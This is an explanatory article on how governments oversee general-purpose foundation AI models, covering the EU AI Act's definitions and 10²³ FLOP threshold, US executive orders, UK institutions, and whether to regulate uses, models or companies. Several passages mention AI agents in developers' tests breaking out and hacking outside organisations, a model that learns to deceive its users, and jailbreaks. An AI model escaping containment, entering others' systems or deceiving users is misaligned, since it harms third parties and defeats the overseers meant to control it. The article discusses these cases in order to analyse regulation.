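# Regulatory oversight of general-purpose foundation AI models

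## What general-purpose models are and who oversees them in 2026

A general-purpose AI model can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks, and many firms can build it into their own products. The same model may draft contracts for a law firm and debug a payroll program for another customer. Many researchers and some laws call these models "foundation models". Regulatory oversight of them covers the laws, agencies and testing arrangements that governments use to try to find out what the models can do and to hold someone responsible for the harm they cause. This oversight is still new. The EU gained the power to enforce its rules on developers only in August 2026, the US federal government relies on voluntary testing, and the UK has no dedicated law.

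Product law usually regulates a product according to its intended use. A regulator of blood-pressure monitors knows who will use the device, what they will use it for, and what a failure looks like. The developer of a general-purpose model cannot give a regulator comparable information, because other firms later decide what to use the model for, and the developer may never hear of those firms.

### How developers make a general-purpose model

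Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues at Stanford University introduced the term "foundation model" in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) for any model trained on broad data that people can adapt to many tasks. They considered "general-purpose model" but rejected it because it did not convey that the model is unfinished and serves as a base on which others build.

Training begins with a very large collection of text, often with images and sound as well. The training program hides part of the material and has the model predict what is missing. BERT, a 2018 Google language model, was trained to fill gaps such as the one in "I like ___ sprouts". OpenAI's GPT models instead predict the next word from the words before it. In both cases the model gives a probability to every candidate word, and the program adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour,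 to make the right word slightly more probable. Nobody has to label the data by hand, because the hidden material supplies the correct answer. This avoids a cost that, as Bommasani and colleagues explain, had limited earlier methods. Because grammar, facts and arithmetic all help with prediction, the model learns some of each.

Two techniques adapt the resulting model to a particular job. In fine-tuning, a company continues the training on a smaller set of examples, which changes the parameters. In prompting, a user describes the task in ordinary language, which leaves the parameters unchanged. Prompting in this sense arrived in 2020 with GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, compared with 1.5 billion for its predecessor. According to Bommasani and colleagues, nobody had trained the model for it or expected it. If developers can be surprised by what their own model does, a list of its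 abilities at release may be incomplete, which should concern regulators.

Unlike a general-purpose model, a credit-scoring model is a narrow system, built for a single task or field. The lender collects records of past loans, each marked "repaid" or "defaulted", and fits a formula to them. In logistic regression, a standard method, the estimated probability of default is p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z is a weighted sum of facts about the applicant plus a constant. With twenty facts, training sets twenty-one numbers. The model produces one probability, which the lender can check against what borrowers later do, and the lender can compare the model's errors across groups of applicants. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official guide to the EU's AI law, lists credit scoring that can deny people a loan among the "high-risk" uses, so the rules can apply to that use. But a bank clerk could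 also paste an application into a chatbot and ask whether to lend. The general-purpose model behind it would answer, although nobody had trained or tested it for that decision.

Thousands of products can be built on one model because training is expensive and adaptation is cheap. In 2021, Bommasani and colleagues observed that almost all leading language systems descended from a few base models, and that Google Search used BERT as one of its signals. An improvement in the base model reaches every product built on it, and a defect may too. Bommasani and colleagues go further, writing that adapted models inherit any flaw in the base, but they also allow that a model capable of toxic output might be tolerable if the product around it has suitable filters. Both observations seem right, and they have different implications for regulation, because a defect in the base model is most efficiently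 fixed there, but whether it hurts anyone depends on what others build.

Laws also need some way to tell large models from small ones, and the usual measure is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training. Engineers count these in FLOP (floating-point operations) and estimate them with a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A token is a word or a piece of one. The six comes from about two operations per parameter when the model makes a prediction and about four more when the program works out how to correct it. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on roughly 300 billion tokens, so training took about 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or 3 × 10²³ FLOP. Compute appeals to lawmakers because it is practical to use. Lenhart, Adams and colleagues, who compare legal definitions of AI for the policy organisation Aspen Digital, note that developers know how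 much compute they have used, which gives them some certainty about which rules apply. It is less clear how well compute indicates danger.

### One product, from chip to patient

The model is the trained network, and the system is the product built around it, including its interface, tools and instructions. Many organisations can be involved in turning a model into a system, as with a hospital tool that listens to consultations and drafts the doctor's notes.

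A chip designer such as Nvidia supplies processors to a cloud company, which rents its data centre to the developer (the "provider" in EU law). The developer trains the model on text that other people wrote, mostly for purposes unrelated to AI, and then sells access to it. Customers send text to the developer's servers, receive text back and pay by volume, but they don't hold the model's parameters. Another company, called a modifier, may fine-tune the model on medical conversations. A software firm then builds a system that drafts medical notes, adding speech recognition, instructions to write in the hospital's format, a check for implausible drug doses and a connection to the patient record. The hospital buys the system, a doctor reads and signs each draft, and the resulting note affects the patient's care.

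The hospital is a deployer, an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work or offers it to users. The software firm is also a deployer in this broad sense, though EU law calls a firm that builds a system on someone else's model a "downstream provider".

Suppose the patient mentions a penicillin allergy and the note leaves it out. The speech recogniser may have transcribed the words wrongly, or the model may have dropped the detail while summarising. The software firm's instructions may have put too much emphasis on brevity, or the developer may have updated the model the week before and nobody downstream had retested it. The doctor may also have signed the note without reading it. The hospital has the faulty note but knows little about how the developer trained the model, and the developer doesn't know what was said in the consulting room.

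The AI Act tries to narrow this gap by requiring developers to give documentation to downstream firms. Smith, Stanley and colleagues (2024), in *General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) Models and GPAI Models with Systemic Risk*, point out that the EU's AI Office can still ask about a model's design and training in more detail than those firms can. In the UK, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that the law leaves developers far too much freedom to pass liability to deployers, who often have fewer resources and are worse placed to spot a risk.

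The chain changes if the developer releases open weights, meaning that anyone may download, run and alter the trained parameters. The software firm could then run the model on the hospital's own computers. Patient conversations would stay in the building, and no supplier could change the model overnight. But the developer could no longer repair the copies, count them or cut off a user who abuses them. Lenhart and colleagues compare the problem with nuclear controls and say that weights are far harder to track than stocks of uranium.

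### From a draft law without a category to enforcement

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, it organised the draft around the intended purpose of each AI system. This approach works for systems with a specific use, such as credit scoring, but the draft had no category for models without a particular purpose. The Stanford paper that popularised the term "foundation model" for them appeared four months later.

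OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, while the draft was still under negotiation, which made the gap hard to ignore. Lenhart and colleagues describe three positions in the later talks. The European Parliament wanted public disclosures for all foundation models, whatever their level of risk. The Council, which represents the member states, preferred a code of conduct and self-regulation because it feared for Europe's emerging AI firms. The Commission proposed heavier duties for the most capable models only. The final text sets basic duties for general-purpose models and additional duties for those that pose "systemic risk". The Act uses this term for large-scale risks that come from the most capable models and can spread through the economy or society. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024.

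The US moved faster, through President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023. The order singled out "dual-use foundation models", broadly capable models that could seriously endanger security, for example by helping a non-expert make a biological weapon, and required their developers to report to the Commerce Department. Smith and colleagues point out that developers had to report safety test results only if they ran tests, whereas the AI Act obliges developers of systemic-risk models to run them. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, but Lenhart and colleagues still find the dual-use idea in later Commerce proposals and technical guidance. California adapted Stanford's definition for SB 53, its law on the largest models, enacted on 29 September 2025.

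Federal policy then moved partly back toward oversight. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the order directs agencies to protect government systems against AI-enabled threats and to work with companies on AI security. The order's opening section, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, still rejects "overly burdensome regulation", and the law firm Alston & Bird, in *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*, notes that the order expressly disclaims any power to license models. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the order sets up a voluntary arrangement in which the director of the National Security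 Agency (NSA) uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered", and participating developers give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before selected partners receive them.

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and obtain access to models for evaluation, according to the law firm WSGR in *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to the lawyer Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations, Euronews reported in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*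 (2026). Some of the incidents began in the companies' own tests, and the Act's definition excludes models used only for research before they are put on the market, so lawyers disagree about how broadly the Act applies, as Constantin (2026) notes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

### Who oversees these models now

The UK has institutions that oversee general-purpose models but no statute governing them. Rough (2026), in *AI safety*, a briefing for the House of Commons, reports that the Labour Party promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models but has not introduced them since forming a government in 2024. New powers to make AI safety regulations under the Crime and Policing Act 2026 remained unused in October. The country's main instrument is the AI Security Institute, which tests models. Its American counterpart began as the AI Safety Institute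 and is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The name follows the federal government's switch from the term "artificial intelligence" to "super intelligence", which Terrill (2026) describes in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*. CAISSI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, inside the Commerce Department. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes one of its projects, a set of 600 chemistry questions, developed with the company Scale AI, that measures how much a model helps a novice with knowledge that could be misused.

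| Jurisdiction | Who oversees general-purpose models | Date and source |
|---|---|---|
| EU | The AI Office enforces the AI Act's duties on developers. | Powers since August 2026; WSGR |
| US federal government | No agency licenses models; CAISSI develops tests, and the NSA's director decides which models a voluntary scheme covers. | October 2026; FedScoop, Federation of American Scientists |
| California | The Attorney General and the Government Operations Agency are the enforcing bodies for SB 53. | Law of September 2025; Lenhart and colleagues |
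| New York | The Attorney General and a new office in the Department of Financial Services share the work under the RAISE Act. | Signed December 2025; duties due to start in January 2027 |
| UK | No dedicated regulator; the AI Security Institute tests models before and after release. | October 2026; Rough |
| China | The Cyberspace Administration of China, with other ministries, supervises generative AI services offered to the public. | Interim Measures in force since August 2023 |

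Oversight differs widely across these rows. The AI Office can compel companies to answer, while the AI Security Institute depends largely on their cooperation. China's rules apply to services offered to the public, so they do not cover a model kept inside a laboratory. The American arrangement is the hardest to judge from outside. In September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that the government had not published the voluntary testing framework it completed in August. Two months later, an Associated Press report carried by PBS News, *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), said that CAISSI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised doubts about the centre's independence.

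A government that wants to do more than test, or to decide that testing is enough, has to settle these matters, roughly in this order:

1. Whether to regulate the model itself, the uses people make of it, or the company that trains it.
2. How to tell a general-purpose model from a narrow system when generality is a matter of degree.
3. Which models get stricter rules, and whether compute, tested abilities or the developer's revenue should draw the line.
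4. What developers must do before and after they release a model.
5. Which duties fall on modifiers and deployers, and who answers for open weights that nobody can recall.
6. How to check that companies comply, and what happens when they do not.
7. What competition authorities should do if a few firms control the models, or the chips and data centres behind them.
8. Whether the rules would themselves protect those firms from smaller rivals.
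9. Which legal form to use: voluntary testing, compulsory disclosure, approval before release, or a general duty to prevent harm.

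## Deciding whether to regulate the model, its uses or the company

A law on general-purpose models needs a set of duties and a trigger that determines who must comply with them. The trigger can be a use, such as screening job applicants, in which case the rules apply to any software that does the screening. It can also be a property of the model, such as its training compute or its score on a test of hacking ability, or a property of the company, such as its annual spending on AI research. Much of the disagreement over which trigger to use is about who can foresee a harm early enough to prevent it.

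### Regulating uses

Most existing law already regulates uses. The venture capital firm a16z, which invests in AI companies and so has a stake in the answer, compares AI to a hammer. The law punishes a person who attacks somebody with a hammer, but it doesn't separately regulate how people make hammers. Similarly, a person who uses a model to commit fraud is liable for fraud whether or not lawmakers regulate how engineers train models.

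*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) defends the position more carefully. It compares general-purpose models with narrow, "task-specific" systems and describes four differences that matter to regulators.

Tools that score job applicants, score borrowers or screen tenants all help somebody make a decision about a person. They raise the same worries about fairness and explanation, so a legislature can write one set of rules for all of them. The uses of a general-purpose model have less in common. It can do this work too, but it can also write children's stories, where the worry is unsuitable material. When it drafts legal documents, it may invent facts or expose a client's secrets, and when it writes software, it may introduce security holes. No single regulatory objective covers all these uses. They do share the model's technical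 properties, such as its size and training compute, but Wang and colleagues consider these poor guides to harm and describe rules based on them as broad but shallow.

General-purpose models are also harder to evaluate than narrow systems. To evaluate a narrow system, an evaluator holds back some records from training, runs the system on them and compares its predictions with what happened. The evaluator knows what to test, because the developer built the system for one task, and knows what kind of input to expect. A second evaluator with the same data and measure should get the same result.

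General-purpose models are harder to evaluate than models trained for a particular job. Evaluators have no single task to test, so they measure general abilities such as reasoning, often with multiple-choice questions. Wang and colleagues find that the scores often have only a weak connection to real work. The possible inputs are also unlimited. Results shift with the prompt and with fine-tuning, so two careful evaluators may disagree about what looks like the same task. For these reasons Wang and colleagues criticise SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers to assess, before release, whether a model could cause critical harm. The governor vetoed it in 2024. Wang and colleagues argue that a developer testing a model in isolation can't observe the users, instructions and workplace procedures that determine whether harm follows.

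The other two differences are legal. General-purpose models raise questions about copyright, defamation, fraud and weapons that narrow systems seldom raised. Each field has its own experts and doctrines, and Wang and colleagues fear that a single AI statute would override them. The supply chain is also longer, so a developer often cannot foresee the final use. Courts usually limit liability to foreseeable harm, but Wang and colleagues do not conclude that developers should escape responsibility.

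Wang and colleagues base their warning about technical rules on an example from farming. European law on genetically modified organisms covers crops altered with recombinant DNA technology. Seed producers responded by turning to mutagenesis, which uses chemicals or radiation to cause random genetic changes. This gave them crops with the same commercially attractive traits, and according to Wang and colleagues these crops may be as risky as the regulated ones, or riskier. An AI company could respond similarly to a limit on training compute, by finding a way to make an equally capable model with less training compute. This is a good argument against rules about how a company makes a model, but a weaker one against rules about what a model can do, because a seed producer could not have escaped a rule about the crop's traits by switching techniques.

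Wang and colleagues do accept rules based on technical properties as a last resort, on three conditions:

1. Rules about uses and consequences are demonstrably impractical for the risk in question.
2. The risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology itself.
3. The benefits of the rule outweigh its harms.

A compulsory filter that stops image generators from making sexual images of real people might qualify for the exception, because that harm is immediate, easy to cause and hard to undo. Biological weapons might qualify too, since a government cannot sensibly wait for the catastrophe. But Wang and colleagues still want regulators to examine the whole "risk chain", from the idea for a pathogen, through its genome data, to a live organism that somebody has to culture, test and disperse. A model may help with the early steps, but the later ones still take materials and a laboratory,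 so governments can screen orders for biological materials and license the researchers who handle them. The exception is still a substantial concession, because fear of catastrophic misuse is one of the main reasons people propose regulating models.

Stoica (2026), in *We don’t imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime*, objects to pre-release rules on similar grounds. Stoica, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-founded the technology companies Databricks and Anyscale, points out that no certifier can predict what a model will do with a tool that nobody has invented yet, and would rather judge AI by what it does in the world, as the law judges people. But Stoica's examples of well-regulated human activity include driving and medicine, and people have to qualify for both before they start. Stoica accepts testing before release as a baseline, so the remaining dispute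 is about how much to rely on it.

### Regulating the model

The hammer comparison assumes that users understand the tool. An employer who buys a recruitment tool usually does not know how the model inside it arrives at a shortlist. The UK government cited this gap in knowledge as part of its case for rules on developers in *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), a response to a public consultation.

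Much like Wang and colleagues, the government thought regulators should concentrate on how people use most AI systems, because the risk depends on where and how they use them. It made an exception for "highly capable general-purpose" models. One flaw in such a model can cause harm across the economy. If hospitals and recruiters automate complicated processes with the same biased model, for example, both may discriminate without noticing. Such models also fit no single regulator's remit, because other firms build them into products that many different authorities regulate, whereas a narrow system is more likely to have one regulator already. The data protection and competition authorities can act against developers in some circumstances, but many regulators struggle to. Existing rules mostly apply to the organisations that deploy AI, which may be badly placed to identify or reduce the risks.

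The government illustrated the problem with a fictional case. Count Your Pennies Ltd, an accountancy firm, buys an off-the-shelf tool from a British company, Quantum Talent Technologies, that shortlists candidates from their application forms. Ms Smith is rejected for a job she is clearly suited to. The recruiting manager can't give her a satisfactory explanation, so she files a discrimination claim, and the investigation finds that the tool discriminates. Quantum had built the tool on a foundation model that a foreign developer had trained on biased employment records.

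The law would usually hold Count Your Pennies responsible, as the last organisation in the chain. Ms Smith might have a claim against Quantum if it had acted as the accountancy firm's agent or had promised in a contract to obey equality law. A negligence claim might also succeed if Quantum had breached a duty of care and the damage was foreseeable. The developer is the hardest to hold liable, partly because some British laws apply only to organisations based in the UK. The accountancy firm is therefore liable for a flaw it could not see, while the developer, which could correct the flaw for every customer at once, has little legal reason to do so. The government worried that this arrangement would also discourage firms from using AI.

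The government's case was hypothetical, so it could say exactly where the bias came from, which would be much harder in a real dispute. As Wang and colleagues point out, once a firm has fine-tuned a model and built it into a product, nobody can cleanly separate the result into its original parts, and a court has to work out what each party introduced. If Quantum's fine-tuning had caused the bias, a rule on the developer would have done little to help Ms Smith.

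Ordinary discrimination law may also apply further up the chain than the British example suggests. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports a June ruling against Workday, which sells recruitment software to employers and so has the same place in the chain as Quantum. Judge Rita Lin allowed most of the contested claims to proceed, including one that the software screens out disabled people by using proxies such as gaps in their employment history. She also held that California's law could protect applicants outside the state, because Workday allegedly acted from its headquarters there. Workday denies the claims and says its tools do not make hiring decisions. The court has not yet decided whether the tools discriminate.

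The Workday case weakens the argument that rules on uses apply only to the employer. It also shows how slow enforcement can be, since the plaintiffs sued in 2023. Such lawsuits are rare, perhaps because many applicants never learn that software screened them. The defendant supplied the screening tool, so the case does not settle whether the developer of an underlying general-purpose model would be liable.

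The British government chose to wait, saying it would legislate only if voluntary measures and existing powers were not enough, and only if it could reduce the risk without unduly harming innovation and competition.

### Regulating the company

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that rules on the most advanced AI should apply to the few large companies that develop it, rather than being triggered mainly by models or uses. They estimate that there are five to ten such companies in the United States. Ball wrote the paper before joining the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy.

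Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that rules on uses can burden far more people than rules on developers. Their example is HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill that would have required an impact assessment whenever AI had a material effect on someone's access to a job, a loan or another important service. On their reading, an employer might have needed an assessment for using a chatbot to draft a job description. Rules on uses may also come too late. If a model learns during training to deceive people, its users will generally be unable to detect this and may themselves be deceived.

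The objection to regulating models is that they keep changing. Developers fine-tune them, combine them and connect them to new tools. A law that requires a report on every "new model" has to define "new". Nobody could comply with a definition that covers every minor adjustment, but a narrower one may miss important changes. Thresholds based on training compute also have problems, and a threshold based on dangerous abilities would give developers a reason not to look for those abilities.

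Some dangers also lie outside any one model. A foreign government could steal an important algorithm from a careless developer, or an employee could sabotage the systems that keep the developer's models safe. Ball and Ramakrishnan also imagine a developer with a highly capable agent that knows nothing about dangerous pathogens and a much weaker model that knows about them. Each might be tolerable alone, but together they could be dangerous, and a regulator that assessed them one at a time could miss that danger.

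One argument for regulating the company is an analogy with banking. American regulators approve drugs one product at a time, which makes sense because a drug that has left the factory rarely becomes riskier through anything the manufacturer does later. But a failure inside a bank can suddenly make a safe financial product dangerous, so regulators supervise many financial firms as a whole, under rules that vary with characteristics such as size. The analogy seems to fit a model that customers reach through the developer's servers, because the developer can change it at any time and has to keep defending it against new attacks. It fits open weights less well, because the developer can't change copies that people have already downloaded.

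Ball and Ramakrishnan draft an illustrative trigger that covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They do not commit to particular duties, which could range from disclosure to supervision as intensive as that of nuclear power stations. A company might have to report regularly on any major new capability or dangerous tendency it has found in the models it is training, storing or deploying. It would also report between regular reports if it made a decision likely to create a serious risk, whether or not the decision involved a "new" model.

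A company might try to split its spending among subsidiaries to stay below the threshold for regulation. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that with so few companies involved, such a split would be obvious. Another objection is that dangerous abilities may spread to models well behind the most advanced ones. They think company-based rules would still be necessary in that case but not sufficient, and they admit they have no very good answer for what else to do.

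*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a group of experts wrote at Governor Newsom's request, is more sceptical about triggers based on the company. Small developers can produce influential and potentially risky models, as the Chinese company DeepSeek has shown. A threshold based on the number of employees might miss even OpenAI and Anthropic, yet cover a large company in another industry that is trying out AI. Ball and Ramakrishnan's draft avoids part of this criticism by counting only spending on general-purpose AI, but a developer that finds a cheap way to build a dangerous model could still remain below the $1 billion threshold.

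Another proposal also draws on finance: a self-regulatory organisation, an industry body whose rules would legally bind all developers of the most advanced AI. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, has reported that the US executive branch was considering one. Critics fear that the industry would capture such a body, or that its rules would stifle development.

### Three harms under each kind of rule

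Three cases test these arguments in different ways: a biased hiring tool, a user who gets a model's help with a cyberattack, and an unreleased agent that acts outside its instructions.

| Harm | Rules on uses | Rules on the model | Rules on the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased hiring tool | Strong against the employer, and sometimes the supplier | Useful if the bias comes from the underlying model | Weak, because most suppliers are too small |
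| Help with a cyberattack | Limited to attackers whom police can identify | Strong if tests find the ability before release | Strong while the developer controls access |
| Agent that acts outside its instructions before release | Weak, because no customer is using it | Depends on when the duties begin | Strong if the company is large enough |

With the hiring tool, a regulator or court can compare how often the employer shortlists men and women from its actual applicants, which gives the evaluation a target and scope that testing the model alone lacks. A rule on the model could still help by making the developer share its test results with Quantum and correct a flaw that affects many products. But no developer can test its model against every employer's application form. Ball and Ramakrishnan do not offer their proposal as a remedy for this kind of harm, and a supplier like Quantum would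 probably spend far less than their threshold.

The cyberattack is different because the use is already a crime. Another rule against it would add little if the attacker is anonymous or lives in a country that will not cooperate. The later steps are also harder to control than they are with pathogens, since an attacker may need only a computer and an internet connection. Hacking therefore seems to meet at least one condition of Wang and colleagues' exception, that other rules be impractical. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* similarly suggests that lawmakers trying to prevent misuse could base the trigger for regulation on tests of the relevant ability, such as finding software vulnerabilities. It is less clear whether regulating the model would do more good than harm, because the people who repair software need the same ability.

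Testing a model before release cannot deal with everything that happens afterwards. Users discover "jailbreaks", ways of getting a model to produce material it would normally refuse to produce. Regulators could require the company to watch for jailbreaks and respond to them for as long as it offers the model. This would help little against an attacker who had downloaded an open-weight model or used one from a developer too small for the rules to cover.

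The third harm happens before there is any customer. A developer gives an unreleased agent a task in a test environment, and the agent gets out and enters another organisation's computers, much as in the incidents that the EU is investigating. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) uses the term "internal deployment" for access to or use of a model exclusively inside the company that developed it, and identifies autonomous AI research as one of the most consequential examples. Rules on hiring or lending don't apply here, because the agent isn't being used for either. The victim might sue, and hacking laws might apply, but those laws generally require that a person intended the break-in.

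Rules on the model would help only if the duties began during training or testing, and lawyers already disagree about whether the AI Act's duties begin that early. Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger, a company that spent $1 billion last year would have duties even if it had released nothing, so a regulator could require it to contain its agents and report escapes. The regulator would still have to decide what counts as adequate containment, which may be harder than imposing the requirement.

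### Combining the three

The three kinds of rule work best against different harms, so a government can use more than one. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British policy, recommends tailored rules for the developers of the most powerful models to complement rules on uses. The UK government had proposed a similar division in 2024, with existing regulators still responsible for uses in their own fields. The EU's AI Act already has separate rules for high-risk uses and for general-purpose models. In the United States, the rules come from different legislatures. According to *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, by the campaign group ARI, three states have enacted laws on safety frameworks, which are developers' written policies on dangerous capabilities. The disability law in the Workday case is federal and decades older.

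Lawmakers can also use one target to decide whom a law covers and another to set its duties. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a statute that would apply to any developer that had trained at least one model with 10²⁶ FLOP, or had spent at least $100 million on the computing for one. The statute's duties would then cover the whole company, including its security and its use of unreleased models. This could bring in a small developer that a spending threshold would miss. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider this approach a sensible intermediate step, although it would bring back some of the difficulties of measuring compute.

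Lawmakers who combine these approaches risk imposing every duty on everyone. Truth on the Market's *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer* (2026) warns that when people treat AI as one object instead of several layers, any risk can justify sweeping oversight. The Texas bill, for example, would have required risk plans and impact assessments from developers, distributors and business users alike. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that it would have forced businesses to answer technical questions that even AI researchers might struggle with. An employer can track which applicants its software shortlists, and a developer can test the model for hacking ability, but neither is likely to do the other's job well.

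## Telling general-purpose models from narrow systems

A law that sets different duties for general-purpose models than for other systems needs a way to tell the two apart. A credit-scoring formula is clearly narrow, and a chatbot that drafts contracts and debugs payroll software is clearly general-purpose, but generality comes in degrees. A transcription model may handle any topic in dozens of languages and still only transcribe, while a model trained on DNA may do many different jobs that all belong to biology. A legislature has to draw a line somewhere among such cases, and a developer has to be able to tell which side a model falls on.

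Governments use different criteria to identify general-purpose models. The EU considers how many things a model can do and uses training compute as a proxy. The UK also considers how a model compares with the best ones available. President Biden's 2023 order added danger to the definition, and California considers what the developer designed the model to do.

### The EU definition and the 10²³ test

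Under Article 3(63) of the AI Act, a general-purpose AI model is one that displays "significant generality", is "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks" and can be built into many other products. The definition applies whether the developer sells access to the model, releases its weights or puts it inside an app. It excludes models that a developer uses only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

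The Act does not specify how many tasks make a wide range. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) appeared on 18 July 2025, two weeks before the duties on developers took effect, and contain a shortcut. The Commission thought it impossible to list every ability that a general-purpose model must have, so it chose two things that a developer can check quickly. A model is probably general-purpose if:

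- its training compute is greater than 10²³ FLOP, and
- it can generate language (as text or audio), or generate images or video from text.

Language is on the list because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and the Commission thinks no other kind of output gives a model such a wide range of abilities. Image and video generators usually have fewer uses, but the Commission considered them flexible enough to include because they can produce almost any picture a user describes.

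The European Commission's threshold of 10²³ FLOP comes from Recital 98 in the Act's preamble. Under that recital, models with at least a billion parameters should count as general if the developer trained them on "a large amount of data" with self-supervision, the method in which the training data itself supplies the right answers. The recital does not define "a large amount". Training compute combines model size and data in one figure, so the Commission needed only one threshold. By the usual rule of thumb, 6 × parameters × tokens, a model with a billion parameters reaches 10²³ FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens. The Commission checked whether this was realistic by estimating the training compute of eight unnamed models with 600 million to 3.8 billion parameters. The estimates ranged from 7.5 × 10²² to 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP.

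Two of the eight models show what the change from size to compute does:

- A language model with 3.8 billion parameters, trained on 3.3 trillion tokens: 6 × 3.8 billion × 3.3 trillion ≈ 7.5 × 10²² FLOP, which is below the line.
- A language model with 600 million parameters, trained on 36 trillion tokens: 6 × 600 million × 36 trillion ≈ 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, which is above it.

The regulated model has 600 million parameters, less than a sixth of the other's 3.8 billion. Recital 98 seems to support the opposite result, because the larger model is well over its minimum parameter count and the smaller one is under it. The Commission could reply that the larger model's 3.3 trillion training tokens are no longer a large amount of data. That may be right, but a court might disagree, and the guidelines are not binding. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively,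 although the Commission will base its enforcement on its own reading.

A developer can also estimate compute from its hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the time they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. One image generator in the Commission's sample took 200,000 chip-hours to train. If each chip could perform 300 trillion operations a second and achieved half of that, the total is 200,000 × 3,600 × 300 trillion × 0.5, or about 10²³ FLOP, almost exactly at the threshold. The Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30%, so acceptable estimates for that model could fall on either side of the threshold.

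This threshold is low by the standards of the leading developers. GPT-3, from 2020, used about three times as much compute. When the guidelines came out, The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reported that Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, had identified at least 201 models that reached the threshold and another 126 that might have. The threshold has not changed since. The law firm Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), from the end of July, still gives 10²³ FLOP and lists no change to the definition in the Digital Omnibus, the regulation that amended the AI Act that month.

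### When the shortcut gives the wrong answer

The test is only "indicative", and the European Commission explains in its *General FAQ* that it is "not an absolute rule". In exceptional cases, a model that passes can do too narrow a set of tasks to count as general-purpose, or one that fails can do a wide enough range to count.

The guidelines give ten hypothetical models as examples. The clearest is a language model trained on a broad range of text with 10²⁴ FLOP, which the Commission considers likely to be general-purpose. The other nine are outside the definition. A language model trained with 10²² FLOP that cannot do many tasks falls below the compute threshold. A chess or video-game model and a weather model, both trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, exceed the threshold but don't generate language or turn text into images or video. The shortcut and the legal definition give the same result for these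 three models.

The shortcut test gives the wrong answer for the other six of the European Commission's ten examples. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP to transcribe speech passes the test because it produces text, but if it can only transcribe, it is not general-purpose. The Commission reaches the same result for models that read text aloud, sharpen images, repair damaged images, compose songs or make sound effects. These examples don't show how often the test fails in practice, since the Commission presumably picked awkward cases on purpose, and most models above the threshold are probably ordinary chatbots or image generators. But a company with an unusual model has to check it against the wording of the Act.

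*European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), an article in Technology's Legal Edge from the law firm DLA Piper, criticizes the guidelines for leaving "significant generality" undefined, which means companies must examine their models' abilities closely. It also suggests that the vagueness is probably deliberate, because the technology changes so fast. The Commission had wanted a test that small companies could apply cheaply. It has one for typical models, but whether other models count as general-purpose is about as unclear as before.

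The Commission says that a small model can count as general-purpose if it is unusually broad, but none of the ten examples is such a model, so developers have nothing to compare their own small models with.

### How the draft differed

The AI Office had proposed a stricter test in the European Commission's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines to clarify the scope* (April 2025).

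| | Draft, April 2025 | Final version, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | More than 10²² FLOP | More than 10²³ FLOP |
| Output | Text, images or both | Language as text or audio; images or video from text |
| Legal effect | A presumption that evidence could rebut | An indicative criterion with exceptions |
| Model trained only on speech | Outside the presumption, but in scope if benchmarks showed comparable breadth | Can pass the test, because speech counts as language |
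| Model trained only on code | Presumed general-purpose, but the developer could rebut this | Can pass the test, because code counts as text; no example given |

The Commission raised the compute threshold because universities and research non-profits had trained several of the models behind the draft figure purely for research. It decided that these did not represent the models the Act should cover. This is a sensible reason to spare academics, but it has little to do with generality. A model trained with 5 × 10²² FLOP can do the same range of tasks whether a university or a company made it, and the higher threshold excludes it in either case.

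In *EU Commission* (2025), the law firm Orrick compares the two versions and considers the final threshold more precise. The description of outputs certainly is, but one of the examples does not match it. The guidelines treat the image-sharpening model as meeting the criterion because it "can generate images", which was enough under the draft. The final criterion requires the model to generate images from text, and a sharpening tool starts from another image.

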